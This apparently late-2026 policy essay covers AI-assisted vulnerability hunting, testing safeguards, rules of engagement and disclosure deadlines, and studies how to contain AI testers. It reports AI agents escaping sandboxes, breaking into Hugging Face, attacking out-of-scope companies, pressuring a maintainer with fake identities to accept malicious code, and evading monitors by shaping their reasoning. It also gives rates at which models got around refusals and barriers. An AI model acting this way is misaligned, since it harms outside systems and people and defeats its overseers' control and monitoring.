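In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent three deliberately flawed patches to the developers of the Linux kernel. They used false identities, according to a timeline quoted by Machek (2021) in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*. They wanted to show that an attacker could hide a new vulnerability inside a small, helpful-looking fix. The developers accepted none of the three.

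A leading security conference, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, accepted the resulting paper with scores in the top 5% of submissions. When people objected in November, the conference's chairs sent the authors to their university's ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The conference kept the paper and reconsidered it only in April 2021, after a separate project by the same group caused a public row.

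This time the programme committee found that the authors had told the ethics board too little about the experiment. IEEE S&P (2021) concluded that the study had violated the autonomy of people it affected, and that a controlled experiment on a simulated project would have been at least as informative, with much less potential for harm. The authors withdrew the paper before the committee could vote on retracting it.

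The Linux developers had to decide whether they could trust anything the University of Minnesota had ever sent them. They re-examined 435 contributions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing, so most of the review was needed only because the developers had lost trust in the university.

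Readers of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) argued over whether wasted time is a serious harm. One of the four researchers who first complained to the conference said it is, if the people affected have not consented. Another reader thought comparing "trivial timewasting" with medical experiments trivialised the experiments. The deception and the existence of a harmless alternative are better grounds for condemning the study, because if wasting people's time were enough to require their consent, every unsolicited bug report would need it. Kernel developers don't think such reports need consent. Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, thanked the university for its earlier bug-finding work and added that few researchers who study Linux make the effort to send patches.

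By that standard, a laboratory may search Linux for vulnerabilities without asking permission, provided it is honest about what it sends and helps with the repairs, but it may not experiment on maintainers. In AISI's July test, a Mythos 5 agent used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept malicious code, which is close to what the Minnesota researchers did. Nobody at AISI intended this, but anyone who now repeats such a test on the open internet would knowingly risk it happening again.

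### The defenders' head start

Anthropic's main argument for using Mythos Preview before release was that similar abilities would soon spread to people with worse intentions. According to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026), the company expected this within six to eighteen months. That estimate may have been too long. Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, public models. Leaving flaws unfixed doesn't protect anyone if attackers will find the same flaws anyway.

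How much the head start is worth depends on how many flaws get fixed in time. Let *a* be the chance that attackers would find a given flaw on their own, and *f* the share of flaws that makers fix before attackers can use them. Let *l* be the extra chance that the laboratory's search puts an unfixed flaw in attackers' hands, perhaps through theft. Without the search, the risk per flaw is *a*. With it, the risk is (1 − *f*)(*a* + *l*), so the search reduces risk only if

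*l* < *a* × *f* / (1 − *f*).

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, quoted by Openwall (2026), listed 1,596 reported vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects on 22 May. Makers had patched 97 of those vulnerabilities, or 6%. If *a* is 50% (an invented figure) and makers had patched no more, the search would have been worthwhile only if the chance of a leak was below about 3%. If makers fix a third of the flaws in time, the limit rises to 25%.

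The May figure understates the eventual share, because many reports were recent. eWeek's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* notes that serious bugs took about two weeks to fix on average, and that some fixes appear without a public notice. But a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who are slow to update can end up worse off. Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed Firefox and Windows flaws into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026).

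Big companies can make better use of a head start. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* (2026) reports that one Palo Alto Networks release had more than five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than before. The argument for a head start is much weaker for software that a few volunteers maintain in their spare time.

### Private power over public software

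A laboratory that searches widely for flaws acquires secret ways into software that hospitals, banks and governments use. The best argument for doing this is that the flaws already existed, and that reporting them closes the laboratory's own way in along with everyone else's. This argument is convincing for flaws the laboratory reports promptly, but it doesn't cover exploits the laboratory keeps, and outsiders can't see how many there are. A laboratory relying on this argument should therefore limit how long it keeps working exploits and let someone outside the laboratory check that it has deleted them.

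A laboratory also exercises power when it chooses partners. Schneier and Lie object that one company decided which infrastructure to defend first, though they accept that restricting Mythos Preview was responsible and that giving it first to the makers of the most widely used software was sensible. The makers of medical devices, industrial controls and regional banking software mostly had to wait, although specialists in those fields could have found flaws that Anthropic's engineers would miss.

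Laboratories have good reasons to give large companies access first. The Internet Governance Project argues that checking fixes has become harder than finding flaws, and that Apple can judge a change to its own operating system in ways no outsider can. Wider access would also give thieves more places to steal from. But these reasons don't explain why a laboratory alone should choose the companies. Anthropic also runs the wider access programme it launched in October.

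Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without details. The two-week repair time and the usual delay before publication explain some of this. Unfixed flaws must be kept secret, and Anthropic paid outside firms to check many of its findings. But the Atlantic Council points out that a laboratory could publish totals by type of flaw, the cost of finding them and how maintainers responded, without exposing anyone.

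Even a well-meaning laboratory is a poor judge of its own work. Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey (2013), in *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, warned that pressure to publish and win grants can conflict with ethics. A laboratory racing competitors to a launch is under at least as much pressure. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal place for large security projects of this kind.

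### Work that maintainers did not ask for

Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the security reports curl receives changed from AI-written junk to a large number of good reports. In May the project was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). Stenberg's wife had started to worry about his working hours. He had predicted in Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) that good reports would make the overload worse.

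Flaw reports would have created much of this work for maintainers even without unreleased models, since anyone can search for flaws with a public one. But laboratories add to it, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. They would have had to fix any real flaw eventually, possibly during an attack, but the laboratory chooses how many reports it sends at once.

Laboratories can also pay for some of the work. In March, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million in grants to help maintainers deal with the reports. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million at customer prices, so ten such searches would cost about as much as all the grants. Sending a fix with each report helps too, but the maintainer still has to check it. The Internet Governance Project describes a test in which about 20% of the patches from the best AI system passed every automated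 check but were still wrong.

It is better to ask maintainers first. Anthropic now runs a service called OSS-Scanner for critical open-source projects. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that a curl maintainer applied to join in late October and that the first automated message arrived on 5 November. Curl's developers chose to take part even though Stenberg did not think Anthropic officially says which model does the scanning, which a maintainer deciding whether to join would reasonably want to know.

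### Realistic tests and untested dangers

Testers give a model internet access and remove its safeguards to learn what it could do in a real attack. They have good reason to remove refusals, which hide the model's ability, but that reason doesn't apply to monitoring. Software can read a model's reasoning and alert staff without blocking anything, so testers can leave it on and still measure the model's full ability. OpenAI chose to run its July tests without such monitoring, and that choice harmed people who had no part in the tests.

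Open internet access is harder to justify. Testers can copy the tools and documentation that a model needs onto a closed network beforehand. This loses some realism, and a convincing network takes a long time to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy. Testers are also short of time. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers say they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

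In the same article, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a harder benchmark based on unpublished vulnerabilities. Buying them would cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. One leading AI company told Canal that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder" instead. If that means probing live systems, the company would save money by putting strangers at risk. A laboratory that has already reported a flaw could build a closed test around it while waiting for the fix, which would be cheaper and safer.

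Refusing to test would be a mistake, because the model would be just as capable and the laboratory would have to choose its precautions without knowing what the model could do. Waiting until release would also be a mistake, because a model can do harm before then, as happened when the Hugging Face break-in occurred during an internal test. A laboratory that cannot run a particular test safely can instead assume that the model has the capability being tested and apply the stricter precautions. This will sometimes delay a harmless model that defenders could have used, and the delay will mostly hurt the laboratory and its customers.

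### Five questions for an internet scan

These arguments suggest five questions, to ask in order before a run. The order itself is a proposal.

| Step | Question | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Have the people affected agreed, or does the work qualify for a waiver? | Established in university research; voluntary for companies |
| Necessity | Is the work needed, and does it need an unreleased model? | A proposal; the Menlo Report asks researchers to explain why their purpose requires collecting data or interacting directly with systems |
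| Least harmful method | Could a safer method answer the same question? | Established, and decisive in the Minnesota case |
| Reversibility | Can the laboratory stop the work and undo its effects? | A proposal that builds on the Menlo Report's advice about accidents and stored data |
| Independent approval | Has someone with the power to refuse approved the work beforehand? | Established for much university research on people; a proposal for AI laboratories |

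Suppose an unreleased model has found a flaw in a popular mail server. The laboratory proposes to have the model scan the public internet and count the machines running the affected version.

Researchers who scan the internet cannot ask the owner of every machine for permission. In *Researchers Scanning the Internet*, Ullrich (2025) reports tracking 36 groups that run such scans, and notes that some people consider any scan without permission unethical, while others accept scans that exploit nothing and cause no damage. A brief request for information that a server gives to anyone probably meets the conditions for a waiver, provided that the laboratory identifies itself and lets owners opt out. Such requests are still a burden, because even benign scans create noise for network administrators (Kasama, Endo and colleagues, 2025, *Please Stop Knocking on My Door*).

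The proposal is hard to justify as necessary because the laboratory can get the count without giving a model access to the network. Another group may already have the count, in which case the laboratory can ask for it. If not, an ordinary scanning program can contact every IPv4 address in less than an hour.

An ordinary scanner is also the less harmful method. It sends only one fixed request, which staff can read in advance, so it can't go on to try a password. Anthropic's internal research model, by contrast, went from scanning addresses to breaking into a company's application. The laboratory can still use its model to help write the scanner and analyse the results offline.

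The laboratory can stop a scan at once, but it can't undo a crash on a fragile machine or recover the time administrators spent on a false alarm. The results are a bigger problem, because attackers could use a list of vulnerable servers to choose targets. Storing only the total would remove that danger, but then the laboratory couldn't warn anyone. It could instead pass the addresses to network providers that can alert the owners, and then delete its own copy.

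Approval should be the last step before the first request goes out, so that reviewers can see the whole plan. The Minnesota board reviewed the study too late and with too little information. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, reports that ethics review in security research often comes only after the work. It discusses two proposed remedies, registering studies in advance and sharing review boards between institutions. A shared board with security expertise would suit AI laboratories. It should approve the fixed scanner if nobody already has the count, and reject the version in which the model runs the scan.

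## Setting the scope and supervising a run

The people carrying out an approved offensive run need to know exactly what the approval covers. Penetration testers write this down in an agreement called the rules of engagement, and NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) includes a template. Once the agreement is signed, testers can do everything it lists without asking again, so the list has to be precise.

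### Ordinary rules of engagement

If the clinic from the earlier example hires a firm to attack its booking site, the agreement should state the site's network address, which systems are off limits, and what the testers may do once inside. It should also state the hours of the test and the addresses the testers will attack from, so the clinic's staff can tell the test from a real intrusion.

Each side names a contact who will answer the phone throughout the test. The agreement specifies when the testers must stop, for example if the site slows down for patients or if they find traces of a real intruder, and who can let them resume. The leader of the test team and a senior manager at the clinic sign it.

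Several of the tests that went wrong in 2026 lacked these basics. Anthropic later acknowledged that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did, but AISI was slow to notify OpenAI. According to OpenAI, AISI started its runs on 25 July, stopped them on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August that an OpenAI model was involved. AISI may have needed those six days to work out what had happened, but OpenAI would have heard sooner if they had agreed a deadline for a first call.

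### What changes when the tester is a model

Human testers make up for gaps in a written scope. If the agreement allows internet access for downloading tools, a professional knows that this doesn't include pressuring a stranger to accept malicious code, and a tester who is unsure can call the client. A model usually has only its instructions and whatever it finds in the test environment, and it may work for a day or more with nobody to ask. Its scope therefore has to spell out limits that would be too obvious to include in a human tester's contract.

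Repetition also lowers the acceptable error rate. A firm that carries out 100 tests a year and leaves its scope once in 10,000 tests would expect one mistake a century. A laboratory with the same error rate that does 10,000 runs before each release would expect one mistake per release. The mistakes may also cluster, because every run starts from the same prompt and setup. Opus 4.7, for example, attacked the same company in four runs.

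A model can't take responsibility for a test, so the person who starts the run should sign for it. The agreement should also say that only named people can widen the scope. During the Hugging Face break-in, one of OpenAI's agents treated another agent's message as permission to continue.

### Anthropic's rules for testing partners

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) contains rules for every organisation that tests the company's pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards. Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, and concluded from the July incidents that it needed several. The company says it follows the same rules internally. It asked partners to commit to them but described no inspections, so a reviewer would have to decide what evidence to ask for.

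By default, partners must run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model itself, and the keys for that connection must stay outside the sandbox. Partners must verify all this before every evaluation. This check would have exposed the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular about internet access. A copy of the settings would be poor evidence of the check, because wrong settings were the original problem. A reviewer should ask for a dated record of failed attempts to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox.

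Anthropic allows for evaluations that need internet access. In those cases, it works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect when the model leaves its scope and halt the run.

Correct settings don't help if the sandbox itself has a flaw, and in July OpenAI's models escaped through one that nobody knew about. Anthropic therefore wants partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox beforehand, first by studying its configuration and then by trying to get out. If the model succeeds, it has to stop and report it. This check is itself an offensive run with an unreleased model, so people must supervise it closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally with a second sandbox around the first.

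A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a model will stay contained. Suppose a model would escape once in every 1,000 attempts on average. A partner that made 100 attempts would have about a 90% chance of seeing no escape, but the model would escape about ten times in 10,000 evaluation runs if it tried as hard in each run as it did in the partner's tests. A reviewer should ask what the partner found, how many attempts it made, and which version of the model it used.

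### Tasks with no solution

Partners must also confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, as they did in two of Anthropic's incidents. In a spring review of its training exercises, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of those in its production mix for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and opportunities to cheat.

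The best evidence that a task is solvable is a recorded solution that uses only permitted steps. The partner should also keep a log showing that the target stayed online, because an outage may make a solvable task unsolvable.

This rule is hard to apply to the most informative tests. AISI planted no route into Zero Energy, its hardest practice network, so it probably could not have confirmed a solution in advance. A laboratory searching for unknown flaws in real software has the same problem. In such cases, the laboratory can tell the model that there may be no solution and let it end the task without penalty. This worked well when Anthropic tried it with its internal research model.

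### Scope as an instruction

Anthropic requires every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions. It accepts "You should not access the internet" but not "You do not have internet access."

If someone leaves a connection open, the second sentence becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. The first sentence applies whether or not the network is isolated. In Anthropic's reruns of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model never attacked the real company once a note from the operator prohibited access, which suggests that instructions of this kind can work.

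A reviewer can check this rule more easily than the others by reading the prompts. It would also help to give the model a list of systems before the run and ask which it may attack. A wrong answer would show that the scope is unclear, though a model that answers correctly may still go outside it. AISI's agents had a list of permitted networks, and some still left them.

### Live monitoring

Partners must continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity. The monitor, which can be another model or a set of fixed rules, must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it usually only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

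For its internal evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic adapted the classifier for reinforcement learning because a model that practises under a monitor may learn to evade it.

Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor against its own incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three main incidents. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's repeated statements that the internet was simulated misled the monitor too. Anthropic already knew about these incidents when it built the new monitors, so catching them is weaker evidence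 than catching something new would be.

The written reasoning of OpenAI's models is also becoming a less dependable warning sign. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol could and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers asked Astra to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that told the model to avoid detection, so it doesn't show that Astra hides things of its own accord. Labs still have good reason to monitor actions and network traffic too, as Anthropic requires.

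A reviewer should ask for evidence that monitoring works, not just a statement that it was on. The partner could run a drill in which someone makes a harmless out-of-scope request from inside the sandbox at an unannounced time, and record how long the run takes to stop.

### OpenAI's new controls

On 4 August, before Anthropic published its rules, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies higher-risk evaluations, agrees on scope with outside testers and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credential handling, monitoring, stop conditions and incident reporting. This is a broader range of subjects than Anthropic's rules cover, and those rules set no deadline for telling the laboratory about an incident. But OpenAI only listed subjects to review and gave testers no instructions they could use immediately.

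OpenAI had several controls in place for its own work by the time it released Astra in September. It encrypts the model's files and restricts access to them. It monitors all use of Astra-based models with tools, including their reasoning. Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then spend an initial period under restrictions before more staff could use them as coding agents. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet these requirements until the work complied.

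OpenAI added a check on the model itself, while Anthropic's partner rules focus on the individual run. A laboratory needs both, because a model that is safe in a sealed exercise can be dangerous in a badly configured one. Even when an exercise is well run, the laboratory should find out whether a new model ignores instructions before the exercise begins.

When a monitor detects a problem, OpenAI's system pages people who can stop the work, while Anthropic's internal classifier stops it first and then alerts someone. Stopping first seems better for offensive runs. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 outside systems in less than an hour, so a person who needed an hour to wake up, log in and read the record would have been too late.

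### How often models leave their scope

OpenAI's system card has the most detailed published comparison of how two of its models treat boundaries. OpenAI tested both without the protections used with the released models.

| Situation | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very hard exploit task with easier, off-limits systems nearby | A substantial attack on those systems | 55.4% | 0% |
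| A second model has refused to allow a command | Retrying the command or getting around the refusal | 5% | 0% |
| A warning or access barrier in office work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
| A message board with improper instructions | Following them | 52% | 0% |

The first row comes from the honeypot test that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in. A honeypot test is a run that contains a tempting system outside the scope. Here the bait was a second flag in the surrounding test software. Getting this flag took real effort, but only about as much as an easy ExploitGym task. Astra left the easier flag alone even though it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs.

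Astra's 19% in the office test shows how poorly good conduct in one setting predicts conduct in another. The stakes there were low, and OpenAI's other controls might have stopped many of the attempts, but the model was still looking for ways around a barrier that it had seen. Outside tests also gave a less flattering picture. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out independent findings about Astra's conduct. (A supply chain attack slips malicious code into software that other people install.)

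OpenAI used a honeypot test again for GPT-6 Cyber. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, reports that without the safety instructions OpenAI adds at deployment, the model went out of scope in 0.07% of graded runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, GPT-6 Cyber's rate fell to zero.

At those rates, 10,000 runs without the instructions would produce about 7 excursions with GPT-6 Cyber and about 551 with its predecessor. Even at the lower rate, a laboratory that did 1,000 runs, fewer than it would usually do before a release, would have about a 50% chance of at least one excursion.

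Astra had already scored zero on a similar test without being a specialised cyber model, so GPT-6 Cyber may have inherited most of its restraint and gained only some of it from the extra training.

The test setup probably matters too. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less, yet its 5.51% is about a tenth of Sol's 55.4%. Perhaps a more skilled model has less need to cheat, or OpenAI used different tasks or settings. Socket quotes a different figure for Sol, 48%, from the Astra launch announcement.

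Small counts add further uncertainty. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,330 graded runs, because one excursion in fewer runs would give a higher percentage. If OpenAI saw one excursion in 1,400 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4%, or 40 in 10,000. For the zero result, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit. If no excursions occur in *n* independent runs, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Zero excursions in 1,400 runs would therefore be compatible with a rate of 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000.

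### From a honeypot to real work

Even a very precise honeypot rate would not say how often a model goes out of scope in real work. OpenAI deliberately chose very hard tasks and placed an easier target beside them. Most real runs offer no such shortcut, so the rate of this particular kind of excursion should be lower. If *q* is the share of real runs that contain a comparable temptation, and *h* is the honeypot rate, the expected number of excursions in *N* runs is

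*N* × *q* × *h*.

If one real run in 100 contained such a temptation (an invented figure), 10,000 runs with GPT-5.6-Cyber would produce between five and six excursions, and 10,000 runs with GPT-6 Cyber would most likely produce none.

This calculation leaves out every other kind of failure. The Astra test used two planted services as honeypots, and OpenAI warns that a result of zero there provides limited evidence about other tasks. None of the runs involved a maintainer to deceive or a real company whose name matched the target's. The model might also recognise the honeypot as a test. The overall rate in real work could therefore be higher or lower than 0.07%, and a laboratory shouldn't use that number to justify leaving a connection open.

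The honeypot figures are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for testing whether a prompt change helps. Instructions help some models more than others. In OpenAI's simulated office tests, a policy that told models when to ask for approval cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. More instructions may not fix the failures that remain in a well-behaved model.

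### Who approves and who stops a run

The client signs off on an ordinary penetration test, but a laboratory's own evaluation needs no signature from outside the company, and the team that wants the result may also decide whether the setup is safe. The research team should write the plan, and someone who doesn't answer to that team should see the results of the isolation check before signing it. Requests for internet access or for switching off monitoring should need a separate signature, because these exceptions create most of the danger to outsiders.

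When a contractor runs the test, the agreement should name one person responsible for confirming that the network is closed. Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood the connection, and requiring both to sign off would not have helped if each had trusted the other to check.

Software can enforce some of this. Anthropic is building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections than its new rules require. By default, OpenAI already accepts GPT-6 Cyber customers' requests only from approved networks, according to Riley. A laboratory's software could similarly block a run with reduced safeguards unless there is a recorded approval for that model, prompt and environment. Changing any of the three would require a new approval.

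Far more people should be able to stop a run than to start one. Anyone watching should be able to stop it, including the contractor's most junior engineer, and so should the monitor. Only the person who approved the run should be able to restart it. A mistaken stop costs little. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy cost a median of $168 each, so stopping 100 of them by mistake would waste about $17,000.

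False alarms are harmful mainly because they teach people to ignore alarms. Suppose a monitor catches every excursion but raises a false alarm in 1% of sound runs. At GPT-6 Cyber's honeypot rate, 10,000 runs would produce 7 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so a reviewer who dismissed every alarm would be right 93% of the time. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flawed training exercises. Letting the monitor end a run without waiting for a reviewer avoids the worst result of this habit, as long as nobody can restart the run without reading the record.

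A run should end after a confirmed attack, and also if the target goes offline, the monitor fails, or the model uses a credential that the testers did not issue. If the model's reasoning indicates that a target may be real, a person should check the target before the run continues, because Mythos 5 sometimes recognised signs of a real system and carried on.

Stopping the model may not stop everything it started. In a properly isolated test, closing the sandbox's one outside connection cuts off the model, but programs it has already launched may keep running. If it has reached outside systems, it may have left accounts, files or servers there. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside providers during AISI's test. The shutdown plan should name someone to save a complete record for later review, then cancel credentials and remove anything the model set up on the tester's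 own accounts. That person should not log in to anyone else's system to clean up without the owner's permission.

### The cost in realism and speed

These precautions slow laboratories down. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its pre-release models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also stopped higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks, and at the end of August some of that work was still waiting for manual review or a better classifier. Monitoring also takes computing power.

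Pausing tests is also risky if development continues, because the laboratory then knows less about a model that is becoming more capable. It is better to build these controls between models, when delaying a test does not leave staff using a model whose abilities nobody has measured.

How much realism is lost depends on what the test is for. A closed network with copies of common tools is less realistic than the open internet access that AISI allowed, and a monitor that ends runs early may make a model look less capable than it is. Testers who own every machine in the practice network can avoid much of this loss by putting all of them in scope, so that the monitor has to react only when the model tries to leave the network.

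A clear scope limits what a test of conduct can show, because a model that stays away from a system after an explicit prohibition hasn't shown what it would do without one. Testers can run the same exercise with and without the prohibition, as OpenAI did with its deployment instructions for GPT-6 Cyber, but they should do so only in a sealed environment where they own every system the model might target.

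Anthropic's partner rules covered evaluations, but at the end of August they still did not cover defensive work by partners with access to Mythos 5, a model that also runs without cyber safeguards. Those partners may use the model on live systems they own, where a sandbox is impossible and a mistake can interrupt a real service. Anthropic said it was developing companion rules for them.

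## Handling the vulnerabilities a model finds

A successful run gives the laboratory a description of a flaw and often a program that exploits it. Both are dangerous until the software's maker releases a fix and users install it. Mythos Preview, for example, found a way to forge certificates by exploiting a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have used a forged certificate to put up a fake banking website that looked genuine to every visitor. According to Anthropic, the flaw now has a patch.

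### From the model's report to a public fix

Someone first has to confirm that the flaw is real. At Anthropic, a staff member or an outside security firm reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews flaws found by an automated system, and a second engineer reviews flaws found by the first engineer.

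People use the severity rating to decide which flaws to look at first. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had checked 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. In the May review, reviewers rated only 69% of the real flaws high or critical, although the model had rated all of them that way. A sample of 198 has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance doesn't explain the gap. The April sample probably contained more clear-cut cases. Because the May review covered only flaws the model had rated high or critical, it can't show how many serious flaws the model rated low.

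The laboratory then reports the vulnerability privately to the software's maker. A good report lists the affected versions, gives steps to reproduce the problem and, where possible, proposes a fix. Anthropic labels reports that come from AI. OpenAI avoids public bug trackers, where attackers could read the report.

Once the maker has written a patch, the laboratory can run its exploit against the new version to check that it fixes the flaw. The flaw usually gets a public identifier, and the finder publishes the technical details some weeks later, so that users have time to update. The patch itself can reveal the flaw, so this delay offers only limited protection.

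### Deadlines and exceptions

A deadline for publishing a flaw puts pressure on a software maker that would otherwise leave its users exposed. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets much shorter deadlines for flaws that the company reports on or after 1 January 2027, while OpenAI sets none. The table shows the terms that Project Zero, Google's team of zero-day hunters, published in July 2025. Google also applied these terms to its AI agent Big Sleep, and may have changed them since.

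| Clause | Anthropic (from 1 January 2027) | OpenAI (22 September 2025) | Google (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others; 90 for anything reported before 2027 | None | 90 days |
| Extra time | 14 days if the maker is making progress; more in unusual cases | Open-ended | 14 days if a fix is nearly ready |
| Flaw that attackers already use | 7 days, with 7 more on request | OpenAI may publish without the maker's consent | 7 days |
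| Full details after a fix | Usually 30 days later | Usually when the maker agrees | 30 days later |
| Who may hear before a fix | An outside coordinator, if the maker hasn't replied within 15 days | Government agencies and other coordinators, in some cases without the maker's consent | The public learns the product and the deadline about a week after the report, but no technical details |

OpenAI explained in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it left its disclosure timelines open-ended because it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which makers might need longer to fix properly. This is considerate towards volunteers who maintain software, but without a deadline, outsiders can't tell when OpenAI or a maker is late. OpenAI also reserves the right to deviate from the policy. A fixed deadline with generous extensions seems better to me, because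 someone would have to decide on each extension.

Anthropic's new deadlines have the opposite problem. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by November. If fixes stay that slow, Anthropic will either publish many flaws that still work or grant so many exceptions that the 30 days mean little. The policy's wording is also unclear. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck pointed out that the older version promised details as soon as a patch came out, but elsewhere said Anthropic would wait 45 days after the patch. The new version has the same conflict, with a 30-day wait. The most sensible reading is that Anthropic announces the flaw with the patch and holds back the full technical details until the wait ends.

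Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, who use the company's model to find flaws, originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. Anthropic said that members had pushed for this, partly because they feared becoming targets. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic now let them share findings with outsiders, including open-source maintainers, if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. Lawmakers had argued that secrecy put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, financial regulators had been privately pressing for the same change.

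### Keeping and using a finding

Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's addresses whether the laboratory may keep a working exploit, train a model on it or use it in a later test. OpenAI checks whether it uses the affected software and, if so, alerts its own teams. Any company would do this, but it lets a laboratory protect itself weeks before other users know they are at risk.

Laboratories have some good reasons to keep an exploit for a while, since they need it to check the patch and can use the reported flaw as a realistic task in a closed test. Those reasons are much weaker after the fix has spread, but old exploits are still useful to a thief because many users never update. A reasonable rule would be to store each exploit encrypted, away from the systems where most staff and models work, and to record everyone who opens it. The laboratory should delete it on a set date after the patch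 unless a named person justifies keeping it. The laboratory should decide separately whether to train models on the exploit, because deleting the file does not remove what a model has learned from it.

### More reports than fixes

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals of the flaws that Mythos Preview and its other models have found in open-source software. The totals exclude flaws that Glasswing partners find in their own software.

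| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

Anthropic estimated that 530 of the flaws it had reported by May were high or critical in severity, and 75 of those had patches. The patched share has doubled since then, but Anthropic has reported between six and seven additional flaws for every additional patch. Unannounced patches probably make the true ratio somewhat lower.

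Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so they are reading most of what Anthropic sends. Fixing the vulnerabilities takes longer, and Daniel Stenberg's account of the load on curl suggests why a project may answer quickly and still fall behind on fixes. Anthropic has promised not to send a project large volumes of reports without first trying to agree on a pace.

Anthropic has also accidentally added to maintainers' workload. Its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November, mainly because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates of other Anthropic findings. Some maintainers must therefore have received reports of the same flaw more than once.

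Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of these had gone to maintainers. Some of the remaining 4,147 will be duplicates or flaws that nobody plans to fix, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Disclosure deadlines run from the day the maintainer gets the report, so none applies to these bugs yet. A second deadline, running from the day someone confirms the flaw, would cover them.

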